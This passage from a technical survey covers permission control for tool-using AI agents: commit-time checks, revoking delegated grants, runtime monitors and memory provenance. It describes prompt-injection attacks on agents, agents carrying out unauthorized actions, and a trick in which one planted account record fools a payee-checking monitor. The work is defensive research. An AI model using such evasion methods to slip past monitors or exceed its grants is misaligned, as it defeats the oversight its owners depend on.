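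An agent can also invalidate its own permission. All five models at some point sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, both approved for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain made both changes without protection but only the first with it.

### Which changes should cancel a permission?

That second refusal was sensible only if the approver cared about the ticket's exact version. Tying an approval to the whole version is easy, but it leads to refusals after harmless changes. In the LangChain tests, the protected service refused several changes because a field the agent had never read had changed.

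In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often checks block an operation because of a harmless change. They tested 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and made 1,600 harmless changes just before an operation was due to take effect. A version check blocked 80% of the operations, while a check of written safety conditions blocked none. On the dangerous changes that those conditions covered, both methods prevented every unsafe write. They then added five hazards that the written conditions didn't mention, and the condition check missed all five.

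They also found that the version number should come from the software around the model. When the check used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its requests, a small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the ticket's new version. When the software recorded the number itself, there were no unsafe writes.

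*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) presents BSC-R, a similar check at the moment of commit. When Shu changed facts that BSC-R tracks, BSC-R blocked all 4,403 actions that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. Shu then ran it on 2,560 attacks from the test suite of another system, *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), and it allowed an invalid action in 25% of them. Most of these failures involved facts that BSC-R doesn't track, such as where a piece of data came from.

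CONTINUITY itself allowed none, but that was on its own test suite. Shu also ran a reimplementation of a CommitGate-like check, which allowed 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different service from the original, which is a fair reason not to rank the systems by these figures. The figures do show that a check can enforce its policy perfectly and still miss whatever the policy leaves out.

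### What must be trusted, and what the proofs leave out

Commit-time authorization doesn't require anyone to trust the agent, because the agent can pass on the identifiers of justifications but can't create or alter the evidence. The owner still has to trust CommitGate, the service that makes the change, the services that issue approvals and version numbers, and whoever writes the policy. When Santos-Grueiro fed CommitGate false reports that outdated evidence was current, its first check passed in all three services tested.

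Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean. Every change has a valid justification when it commits, provided that all changes go through the protected service and the service checks and writes in one atomic step. A second result applies to the ticket example. If the policy requires a version premise, the issuers are honest and no two justifications share an identifier, then every accepted justification contains a live approval for the ticket's current version. If an issuer wrongly attached version 8 to approval 3, CommitGate would accept a change that nobody had approved.

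The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python programs in the experiments. They don't cover changes to the policy, recovery after a crash, or how long a service keeps its list of used reservations. If a service deleted an entry too early, somebody could reuse the reservation. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) partly addresses these gaps. If a service stops responding halfway through a change, AID-Guard issues a new reservation only after establishing that the first attempt had no effect and can't have one later.

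No proof can show that the policy lists every fact that matters. Suppose a company forbids deletions during an audit, but the policy for deleting tables doesn't mention audits. CommitGate would approve deleting the orders table during an audit if it had complete and current evidence for the facts the policy does list. Rashidi found the same gap in every enforcement method surveyed. They all assumed an honest policy author, and none dealt with mistakes in the policy itself.

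The guarantee also doesn't cover a change that reaches the resource by another route. At PocketOS, a check in the agent's own deletion tool would not have stopped a request sent directly to Railway with the token the agent had found. To stop it, Railway's own delete command would have had to require a current approval for that volume.

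## How can delegated permission be withdrawn from agents already at work?

A check at commit can show whether a grant is still in force, but agents often get their permissions from other agents instead of from the owner. Suppose an owner gives a planning agent access to a database. The planning agent passes that access to a research agent, which starts jobs on another company's servers. If the owner withdraws the first grant, somebody has to work out who else loses access and stop the work those agents have already started.

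### A graph of grants

Delegation forms a graph in which the owner is the root and each arrow is a grant from one party to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the arrows can branch and merge. An agent may therefore hold the same permission from two grantors.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat such grants as alternatives. An agent keeps a permission as long as at least one unbroken path of grants leads to it from a root. If $reach(G)$ is the set of agents that the root can reach in graph $G$, the agents that should lose permission when somebody withdraws grant $e$ are

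$$T(e,G) = reach(G) \setminus reach(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

A program can find them by following the arrows twice, once with $e$ in the graph and once without it.

Suppose the owner grants access to a planning agent and a billing agent. Both pass it on to a research agent, which passes it on to a translation agent. If the planning agent withdraws its grant, no agent should lose access, because the billing agent's grant still supports the research and translation agents. A simpler program that revokes access from the recipient and every agent below it would cut off both.

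A program can also revoke too little. If the planning agent's grant was the only one, the research and translation agents should both lose access. But if the translation agent belongs to another company, a program that searches only the first company's records will leave its access in place.

A program needs to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose the planning and billing agents both withdraw their grants to the research agent. If the program evaluates each withdrawal separately and then combines the results, it revokes nobody's access, because each time it finds the other grant still in the graph. The research agent therefore keeps its access without any valid grant.

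Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Thirteen of the 25 included an agent with more than one grantor. Their method preserved access in all 320 cases where the simpler program would have cut off an agent that still had another grant. These runs don't show how common shared agents are in practice. The method gives the right answer only for the grants and withdrawals that the checking party has received. A policy that requires two approvals at once needs a different formula.

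### Same permission now, different permission later

A list of who currently has permission isn't enough to work out the effect of a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example in which an organization withdraws its grant to agent 1 after agent 2 has scheduled a data export.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | organization to agent 1, agent 1 to agent 2 | the same two, and organization to agent 2 |
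| Who may export before the withdrawal | both agents | both agents |
| May agent 2 export after the withdrawal? | no | yes |

Before the withdrawal, permissions are the same in both histories. Even a full list of who can reach whom through grants would be identical. The extra grant in history B makes no difference until the organization withdraws the other grant.

Choi and colleagues use this idea to define exactly what a system has to remember. For a history $h$, let

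$$\rho(h) = \{z : h \text{ followed by } z \text{ is valid}\},$$

where $z$ is any future sequence of grants, revocations and uses. A system may store two histories in the same way only if $\rho$ is the same for both.

For one permission and $N$ agents besides the owner, a system without revocation needs about $N$ bits, one per agent to record whether it has the permission. A system with revocation needs about $N^2$ bits in the worst case, one for each possible direct grant. For ten agents, revocation therefore raises the worst case from about 10 bits to about 100.

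Knowing who can reach whom isn't enough to determine who keeps access after a revocation. Suppose the owner grants the permission to the first of $N = 10$ agents, and each agent passes it to the next. There are $N(N-1)/2 = 45$ possible extra grants that skip one or more agents in this chain. Adding or removing any of them doesn't change who can reach whom, but each could be the grant that preserves an agent's access after a later revocation. Limiting every agent to one grantor reduces the memory needed, but it also rules out the independent grant that let agent 2 keep its access in history B.

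### Can a model keep the record?

A database can easily store a hundred bits, but keeping the record is difficult when a language model does it in its own notes, before it is clear which grant will matter later.

Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The models received eight batches of eight events, and at each step saw only the new batch and their own notes of up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers then announced a revocation and asked whether an action was still allowed. They used 96 pairs of histories with opposite answers and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right.

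| What the model had when it answered | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact list of grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

The exact list would always have fit in the notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. In one group of tests, Gemma's notes kept grants but dropped the earlier grants they depended on. In the tests with expiring grants, Gemma's notes were good enough for 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts described the exact list as complete and warned that the notes might have gaps.

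Summaries written by software can fail more completely. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when given the full history and none when given an automatic extract of up to 256 tokens. The extracts for the two histories in each pair were identical, so no model could have answered both correctly. The zero score is due to what the extracts left out and isn't evidence of how well GPT-5.6 reasons.

Four open-weight models did similarly badly with short extracts, getting between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. They got 15 or 16 right when a trusted service also told them whether the action was allowed. The improvement is unsurprising because the service gave them the answer, but it is a good reason to have agents ask such a service instead of working out permissions from notes.

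A model can still propose a forbidden action, so the service must also be able to block it. In 128 runs where the software only advised Qwen, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions and all eight took effect. In another 128 runs, a gate checked each action against the trusted record and blocked all eight unauthorized actions that Qwen attempted. Qwen's judgment was no better with the gate, so the gate needs the complete record of grants that the model failed to keep.

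### Eight kinds of revocation

VERA's formula defines revocation in one way, but owners withdraw permission for different reasons. If an employee moves to another department, the permissions that employee gave to colleagues should usually remain, but the owner may want to cancel those too if the employee abused the permission.

Hagström and colleagues (2001) classified revocations by three choices, which make eight combinations. Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* explains them as follows.

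| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to permissions the person passed on? | they stay (local) | they go too (global) |
| What happens to grants the person has from others? | they stay (weak) | they go too, if those grantors depend on the revoker (strong) |
| Can somebody grant the permission again? | yes, because revocation only deletes the grant | no, because a lasting prohibition overrides new grants |

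In these terms, VERA's revocation is weak and global, and it allows a new grant. This suits an agent whose task has ended but is wrong for a hijacked agent, which would keep its access through any other grantor.

Cramer and Casini found that the original definitions of revocation could give different results depending on the order of two nearly simultaneous actions. Suppose Ana has given the same permission to Ben and Cleo. Ben is about to grant it to Cleo as well, while Ana is about to make a strong, global revocation of Ben's permission. Cleo keeps her access if Ana acts first but loses it if Ben does, even though Ana granted it to her directly and has no objection to her having it. Cramer and Casini propose testing definitions of revocation against general postulates, much as logicians do with belief revision.

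### Usage control and the "new enemy" problem

Traditional access control decides whether to allow access before it begins. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, argue that this is inadequate for long-lasting access. Their model adds ongoing authorization, in which the system rechecks permission during use, continuously or at intervals, and ends access if somebody has revoked it. They noted that systems rarely did this at the time.

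Usage control suits agents well because it can recheck permissions during a session, which may last for hours. But Park and Sandhu deliberately leave delegation and the details of enforcement to later work. A system that checks every minute can leave a revoked permission usable for up to a minute, and a check that reads a copy of the permissions made before the revocation won't detect it.

Large services do keep many copies of their permissions. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe Google's system for storing and checking permissions, which services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube use. It keeps copies in data centres around the world, and a change takes time to reach them all. This can cause what they call the "new enemy" problem:

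1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document.
2. Alice asks Charlie to add new text to the document.
3. Bob opens the document, and a server that still has the old list shows him the new text.

Always checking the latest permissions would prevent this, but it would require slow communication between continents for every request. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token, called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves the new text, Zanzibar checks Charlie's permission against the latest list and returns a token. The document service stores the token with the text in one atomic write. When Bob tries to read the text, the service sends the token back, and Zanzibar has to use permissions at least as recent as the token:

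$$T_{removal} < T_{text} \leq T_{check}.$$

The check therefore includes Bob's removal. If Alice removes Bob after Charlie has saved the text, a slightly old copy of the permissions may still let Bob in briefly. That is usually tolerable, because Bob could have read the same text a moment earlier. Using old permissions would be unacceptable for an agent about to delete the document, and Zanzibar checks changes to content against the latest permissions. However, the check and the change need not be in the same transaction, so a short gap between them can remain.

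### Authority epochs

An authority epoch is a number that increases whenever an agent's permissions change. Each approved request includes the epoch at the time of approval, and the service that carries out the request rejects it if the epoch has since increased.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that gets approval for an order in epoch 41. While the order is queued, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the service rejects it, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit.

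In Shajari's design, the epoch increases only if the agent's permissions change, so nobody has to approve pending work again when new evidence leaves them unchanged. But one epoch number covers all of an agent's permissions, so even raising the trading limit would start a new epoch and reject a queued order that was within both the old and new limits. The tests covered only one trading application with a simulated broker, so they don't show how often such rejections would happen in practice.

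### When a permission is withdrawn and restored

Suppose that on Monday a company withdraws an agent's permission to edit its website because of suspicious changes, then restores it on Tuesday after fixing the agent. One of Monday's edits is still in a queue, and a service that checks only whether the agent has permission now would publish it. The company restored permission for new work and never approved the old edit, so the restored permission has to count as a new one that doesn't cover earlier edits.

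Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, give every permission a generation number that changes when somebody withdraws and restores it. Work from an earlier generation can't go ahead without new approval. They tested this by removing one safeguard at a time from their system, WTB, and running each version in 120 cases (20 situations with three agent runtimes and two databases).

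| Version | Correct cases | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 120 | 0 |
| Without generation numbers | 114 | 6 |
| Without a link to the exact attempt that produced the work | 108 | 12 |
| Without single-use approvals | 108 | 12 |

All six unsafe actions in the second row happened after somebody had withdrawn and restored a permission. There are also six combinations of runtime and database, so this looks like one situation failing in every combination. The result shows that the generation number is necessary in that situation, but not how often the situation arises. Two other complete implementations also got all 120 cases right, so the protection doesn't depend on WTB's design.

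Each generation number covers one permission, which avoids some of the unnecessary rejections that a single epoch can cause. Li and colleagues changed permissions during 24 real agent calls. The software blocked publication in all 12 calls where the change affected the permission the agent's work relied on, and allowed it in the 12 where the change affected something unrelated.

Grants further down the graph need a rule too. If the organization in history A restores agent 1's permission, agent 2 automatically regains its own if the system kept agent 1's grant to agent 2 in an inactive state. If the system deleted that grant, agent 1 has to make it again. Choi and colleagues analyse both rules. Deleting the grant is safer when the withdrawal was a response to misconduct, because restoring one agent then doesn't silently restore all the others.

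### Stopping queued and delegated work

An epoch stops old requests only at services that check it. After a revocation, an owner will also want to know whether every such service has received the change and whether any old work is still on its way.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why the usual signs that an agent has stopped don't show that its delegated permission has been withdrawn. Suppose a worker on a remote server acts for two owners, A and B. A's agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a supplier. A then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local process exit. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting the worker down would prevent that, but it would also stop the work it is doing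 for B.

They define a condition called root-scoped quiescence, which concerns only permission from one root. Each service that can carry out a protected action installs a fence, a rule that rejects every later request relying on the withdrawn permission. Let $a$ be that permission, $b_p$ the moment when service $p$ installs its fence, and $auth(k)$ the set of permissions behind an accepted action $k$. The central requirement is

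$$a \in auth(k) \;\rightarrow\; k \text{ came before } b_p \qquad \text{for every service } p \text{ and every action } k \text{ it accepted.}$$

In addition, the services must account for every action that was pending at the time of the withdrawal or that they accepted between the withdrawal and the fence. The protocol has six steps:

1. Record the withdrawal in a permanent ledger. From then on, nobody can make new grants from the withdrawn permission. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the messages in transit.
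2. Find all the work that currently relies on that permission.
3. Install a fence at each service.
4. Follow each task, credential, timer and message to a definite end, such as completion, rejection or expiry. Work that B's permission also fully supports may continue, but only after the system has explicitly switched it to B's permission in one atomic step.
5. Collect a signed report from each service.
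6. Combine the reports, and match every message that one service sent with a record of what happened to it at the other end.

Step 6 is necessary because two services can both truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them.

The protocol returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the reports meet every condition. "Not quiescent" means someone has found work that could still take effect. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and the protocol never changes this verdict to "quiescent" just because time has passed.

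Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly declares quiescence if its assumptions hold. The most demanding assumptions are that the list of services is complete, that each service enforces its fence, and that nobody can act except through the listed services. If a supplier offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check the outcome of a request, the verdict remains indeterminate, perhaps permanently.

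The software gave the expected result in all 17 test cases. A separate program agreed on all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately altered records. The most useful comparison was between ways of stopping a late action that the agent had already scheduled. The action still took effect in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where the controller withdrew the permission without a fence. With a fence, the action failed in both ordinary cases, in the case with a restart, and in the case where a process had loaded its information before the withdrawal. The tests ran without any outside service, so they show that the protocol's logic works but not that real suppliers could meet its conditions.

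### What revocation cannot recall

Quiescence covers only what can happen next, so it doesn't reverse a payment that a service accepted before its fence, or undo any physical effect. Reversing a payment is a new action that needs its own permission, which the agent that made the payment may have just lost. An owner who wants the money back therefore has to give the job to somebody else or grant the agent a separate permission limited to refunds.

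Information an agent has already read is harder to withdraw. If an agent reads a salary file at 9:00 and loses access at 10:00, the salaries may remain in its context, its notes and any summary it has sent to other agents. Zhou and Zhang count cached results that outlast access to their source as an unsolved problem of delayed work. The software can delete the copies it has tracked, but it can't make a person or an outside company forget the salaries.

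Park and Sandhu wanted usage control to cover copies that have already left the owner's system, as digital rights management tries to do for books and music. Enforcing the restrictions requires trusted software on the recipient's machine. A company could set this up for its own agents, but it can't impose it on the recipient of an ordinary email.

### The cost of asking again

Short-lived permissions limit the damage when a revocation notice doesn't arrive. Suppose an agent works for eight hours, and the services it uses check only whether its permission has expired. If the permission is revoked during that time, the agent can keep using those services until the permission expires.

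| How long each permission lasts | Permissions needed in eight hours | Longest time a withdrawn permission can remain usable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 1 | 8 hours |

If somebody is equally likely to withdraw a permission at any moment, it stays usable after withdrawal for half the maximum possible time on average. Software can renew a permission 96 times a day without trouble, as long as each renewal checks that the original grant still exists. A person asked to approve 96 renewals a day would probably stop reading them. It therefore makes sense for software to recheck the grant often and ask the person again only when the agent needs something the grant doesn't cover or somebody has withdrawn it.

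Researchers are also trying to reduce how often agents ask users for approval. Prudentia, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review, gives the agent the access rules while it plans, so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Another approach lets users save a decision to allow, refuse or ask about a type of action, and reuses it later. A saved "allow" is a grant that can outlast the reason for it, so the system should record it with the other grants, give it an expiry date and let the user withdraw it like any other.

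## What can a monitor check while an agent runs?

If a user saves a decision to allow or refuse a type of action, a program called a monitor has to compare every later tool call with that decision. The monitor goes through a run's events, such as reads, writes and approvals, one at a time and checks them against a written rule. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. It covers only the run in progress, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do.

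De Giacomo and colleagues built a robot monitor that checked whether the rest of a known program could still reach its goal. A language-model agent has no such program, so most rules for agents concern what has already happened.

### A rule as a state machine

Temporal logic expresses statements about the order of events. Take the rule that an agent must not write a record unless it has read the record since its last change:

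$$\square\,\forall r\;\big(write(r) \rightarrow \bullet\,(\lnot change(r)\;\mathcal{S}\;read(r))\big)$$

The symbol $\square$ means "at every moment" and $\bullet$ means "at the previous event". $\mathcal{S}$ stands for "since", so $p\;\mathcal{S}\;q$ means that $q$ happened at some point and $p$ has been true at every event after it. $write(r)$ means that the agent writes record $r$, and $change(r)$ means that anyone, including the agent, writes it.

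A monitor can check this rule by storing only which of three states each record is in, rather than the whole history. Every record starts as Unread.

| Current state | The agent reads it | Somebody else changes it | The agent writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | Fresh | Unread | Violated |
| Fresh | Fresh | Unread | Unread |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The agent's own write also returns the record to Unread, because a write is a change. Now suppose the shop's agent can edit the free-shipping threshold:

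| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads 100 | Fresh | undecided |
| 2. The agent writes 90 | Unread | undecided |
| 3. The agent reads 90 | Fresh | undecided |
| 4. A colleague changes it to 50 | Unread | undecided |
| 5. The agent writes 80 | Violated | false |

If the monitor receives the fifth event as a request, before the write runs, it can refuse the request and the threshold stays at 50.

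A version-checked write would also have caught this. But a temporal rule can also cover records that the agent only reads. If the hospital required an agent to have read the whole rota since the rota last changed, the monitor would have refused agent B's request to take Bob off call, because agent A had removed Alice after B last read the rota.

### True, false and undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define a verdict by considering every way in which the run could continue. If $u$ is the sequence of events so far and $\varphi$ is the rule, then

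$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } uw \models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } w, \\ \text{false} & \text{if } uw \not\models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } w, \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent breaks the rule about reading before writing the first time it writes without reading first, and nothing it does later can change that. Until the run ends, the agent could still break the rule, so if the monitor has raised no alarm, that shows only that the agent has kept the rule so far.

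By contrast, the rule "The agent reads the deletion policy at some point" becomes true when the agent first reads the policy, and stays true. A monitor can never decide whether "Every request eventually gets a reply" is true, because a late reply may still come and a new request may go unanswered. If the rule sets a ten-minute deadline, the monitor can report a missed reply, but it still can't confirm that every future request will get one in time.

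### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a run and can intervene only by stopping it. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing later in the run can undo it.

The rule about reading before writing is a safety property, but "The agent must eventually tell the customer about the delay" is not. A monitor can't enforce the second rule by stopping the run, because the agent would then never tell the customer. Schneider's result also excludes some rules about secrecy. Checking that a public report doesn't depend on secret salaries requires comparing it with the report the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, but a monitor observes only one run. Even when a rule is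 a safety property, a monitor can enforce it only if it can prevent the forbidden step.

Monitors for agents usually refuse a single call and let the run continue. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose rules use "previous", "since" and "once", where "once" means something happened earlier. One of its airline rules requires the agent to look up a reservation before changing it. The paper proves in Lean that the program's result for a rule always matches the rule's meaning in temporal logic. If a fact is missing or malformed, LeanGuard refuses the call. Without this refusal, a rule such as "nobody has frozen this account" could pass because the account's details had failed to load.

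Five Qwen models attempted the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench with and without LeanGuard. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. The design guarantees that none get through, so LeanGuard's effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it told them which rule they had broken, a difference small enough to be chance. They completed 68.9% when it refused calls without giving a reason.

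The drawback was much greater in a second test, in which attackers tried to make the agents misbehave. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents could only read, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely needed a write, the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

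### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how well general rules detect attacks without running an agent. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that each look harmless. An existing monitor, MonPoly, checked the STAC runs, and a program with the same rules checked the AgentDojo runs. Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

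- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking
- removing a protection, such as unlocking a door
- moving money
- sending information out
- changing a device or a setting

The AgentDojo runs below all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Legitimate AgentDojo tasks | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
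| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

For STAC, the count includes only alarms at the final, harmful step. In AgentDojo, an alarm came before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%.

These figures provide very little evidence about temporal logic, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The rules therefore treated every payment as unapproved, and a plain list of risky tool names would have raised the same alarms. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of legitimate runs, because a banking agent's normal work includes moving money.

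The approvals are missing because of how the tests work. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can never approve anything the agent proposes. In STAC, an approval came before the harmful step in 3 of 483 runs. Kekatos and colleagues then examined 1,980 runs of τ-bench, where agents have to ask for confirmation, and found permission before a change in 52.5% of them. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't measure how well a monitor detects them.

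The AgentDojo and STAC traces also lack times, session identifiers and the state before and after each action, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. In one, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This test shows that the monitor can handle elapsed time, but it doesn't measure how often agents act on expired consent. The rule about reading before writing would be just as hard to test on these traces, because they record the agent's tool calls but not changes made by others.

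### Rules that use the agent's history

Past records helped when the traces included them. An attacker's bank account usually appears only in the text of a planted message, while a real supplier also appears in past transactions. The researchers therefore wrote a narrower rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. A similar rule covers email to unknown recipients.

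| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer of money | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Any sending of information | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

Across the combined runs from many models, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms in banking and 37 in the office tasks. They could not add any, because they flag only a subset of what the broad rules flag. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with an unnecessary interruption.

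An attacker can also write into the history that the monitor reads. The researchers planted one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a known payee. This cleared 94% of the banking runs that the narrow rule had flagged, and a similar line cleared 99% of the office runs. They then changed the rule to accept a name only if a lookup the agent had made returned it. The planted line then cleared no runs, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions raise identical alarms on traces without the planted line, so testing only on those traces would not have revealed the weakness. An attacker who controls the lookup tool can still defeat the revised rule.

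### One component that commits every change

A monitor can also check the state that an action would produce, instead of the events that led up to it. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, presents a design in which agents can only propose changes. Each agent sees the part of the state that it needs, and a single component, the meta-agent, sees everything and commits changes. It handles one proposal at a time:

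1. It works out the state $\hat{s}$ that the proposal would produce.
2. It checks each invariant on $\hat{s}$, in a fixed order.
3. If an invariant fails, it keeps the old state and either rejects the proposal or passes it to a person.
4. If every invariant passes, it makes $\hat{s}$ the new state.
5. In every case, it adds one entry to a permanent log.

The proof is by induction. Let $I$ stand for all the invariants together and $s_k$ for the state after $k$ steps. Nothing but the meta-agent can change the state, so

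$$s_{k+1} = s_k \quad\text{or}\quad \big(s_{k+1} = \hat{s} \ \text{ and } \ \hat{s} \models I\big).$$

If $s_0$ satisfies $I$, so does every later state. Because the models are unpredictable, Sterling puts all their replies, and the order in which their proposals arrive, into one sequence $\omega$ and proves the result for every possible $\omega$. The result therefore holds even if the agents are wrong or malicious. It no longer holds if a person reviewing an escalated proposal approves a change that breaks an invariant.

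Bailis and colleagues' test picks out the invariants that need coordination, while this design coordinates every change, including purchases from a shared budget.

Preserving an invariant doesn't guarantee progress, though. Suppose the canary cluster used this design, with the invariant that a canary has the same image as its service. B proposes geo-canary with the bad image, and the meta-agent accepts it because geo has the bad image too. A then proposes the good image for geo. The meta-agent rejects this repair because the two images would differ, and both deployments stay on the bad image until somebody proposes changing them together. The log would at least show which invariant blocked A. Sterling leaves for later work the question of whether good things eventually happen.

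### Correct records and a different world

One of Sterling's examples is an organisation that finds security flaws in other people's software and publishes them once a fix exists. Its nine invariants fall into two groups.

| Where the facts come from | Example of an invariant |
|---|---|
| The organisation's own agents (four invariants) | Send no more than a set number of reports to one maintainer within a given period |
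| Also from observations of the outside world (five invariants) | Publish no details until the maintainer has released a fix or the agreed deadline has passed |

In the first example, the meta-agent counts the reports its own agents have sent through the system, and the count is right as long as nobody sends reports by another route. In the second, an agent has to read the maintainer's release notes and record whether the fix is out.

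Suppose the agent mistakes a test version for the final release and records the fix as released. The meta-agent checks the invariant against this record, finds that it holds, and allows publication. Attackers can then read about a flaw that users cannot fix. The theorem is still true, because every recorded state satisfied the invariants.

Let $s$ be the recorded state and $w$ the state of the world. The theorem guarantees $s \models I$, but the organisation cares about $w \models I$. The first implies the second only if $s$ and $w$ agree on every fact that $I$ uses. Sterling relies on the surrounding software to record those facts faithfully, and its proof does not cover that step.

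### Claims an agent has stored and claims it can support

An agent's memory has the same problem, because storing a claim doesn't give the agent a reason to believe it. In an example from *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent reads in an untrusted document that the user likes to share data publicly. A later clean-up of the agent's memory turns this into a line in the user's profile. In the next session, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

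Their design gives every stored item a type, such as an observed event, somebody's report, an interpretation or a guess by the model, and links it to the items it came from. An item that depends on a guess or an unverified document can never become an observed event or an attributed report, however often the agent summarizes it. Before the agent makes a statement about itself, the user or people they deal with, a checker looks for a stored claim that

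- says exactly the same thing
- has the support that the policy requires
- is valid at the present time
- may go to this recipient

The policy may require two independent sources. Copies of one document shouldn't count twice, so He and Yu trace each claim back to its original sources. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the accepted original sources of claims $u$ and $v$, the claims are independent only if

$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \qquad R_v \neq \emptyset, \qquad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset.$$

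When a source turns out to be bad, a claim that relied on it remains accepted if another complete set of sources still supports it, as in truth maintenance.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 24 cases that they wrote themselves. In 19, the agent was about to say something that was unsupported, outdated, confidential or in need of a qualification. The prototype let none of these statements through unqualified, and it allowed all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule based only on source labels let 18 of the 19 through. The cases contained ready-made structured claims, so the test shows that the rules work as written, but not whether software can find every such claim in a model's ordinary prose, which is probably harder.

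*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and has a language model score the run that produced each memory for evidence, completion and similar qualities. It keeps the score with the memory to influence later retrieval. Agents with MemGuard did better than agents with the strongest earlier memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 7.9 percentage points on web tasks. These results are better evidence of usefulness than 24 constructed cases, but a high score does not guarantee anything about a particular memory.

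### Recovered state and queued permissions

Software can also bring back information that somebody deliberately removed. Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer rewind a session, after which the agent no longer sees the cancelled turns. But the component that copies sessions into long-term memory reads the full log. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that this component copied cancelled turns in six of nine test histories. Filtering the log before copying prevented this in all nine.

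They argue that a component must check at the moment of use that stored state or a stored permission is still valid, even if another component has correctly recorded a cancellation or an approval.

In one test, two customers, Alpha and Beta, shared a service that runs language models. Such services save the model's intermediate results for the opening of a prompt so that other requests with the same opening can reuse them. Alpha's request began loading saved results for a shared opening of 256 tokens, but the load failed after 128. The index still listed all 256, and Beta's request used them. In all ten runs, the model then produced a well-formed tool call that named Alpha as the customer instead of Beta. The researchers recorded these calls without executing them.

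Reusing the first $r$ tokens requires at least

$$Q_{:r} = C_{:r}, \qquad \pi_h = \pi_d, \qquad [0,r) \subseteq V.$$

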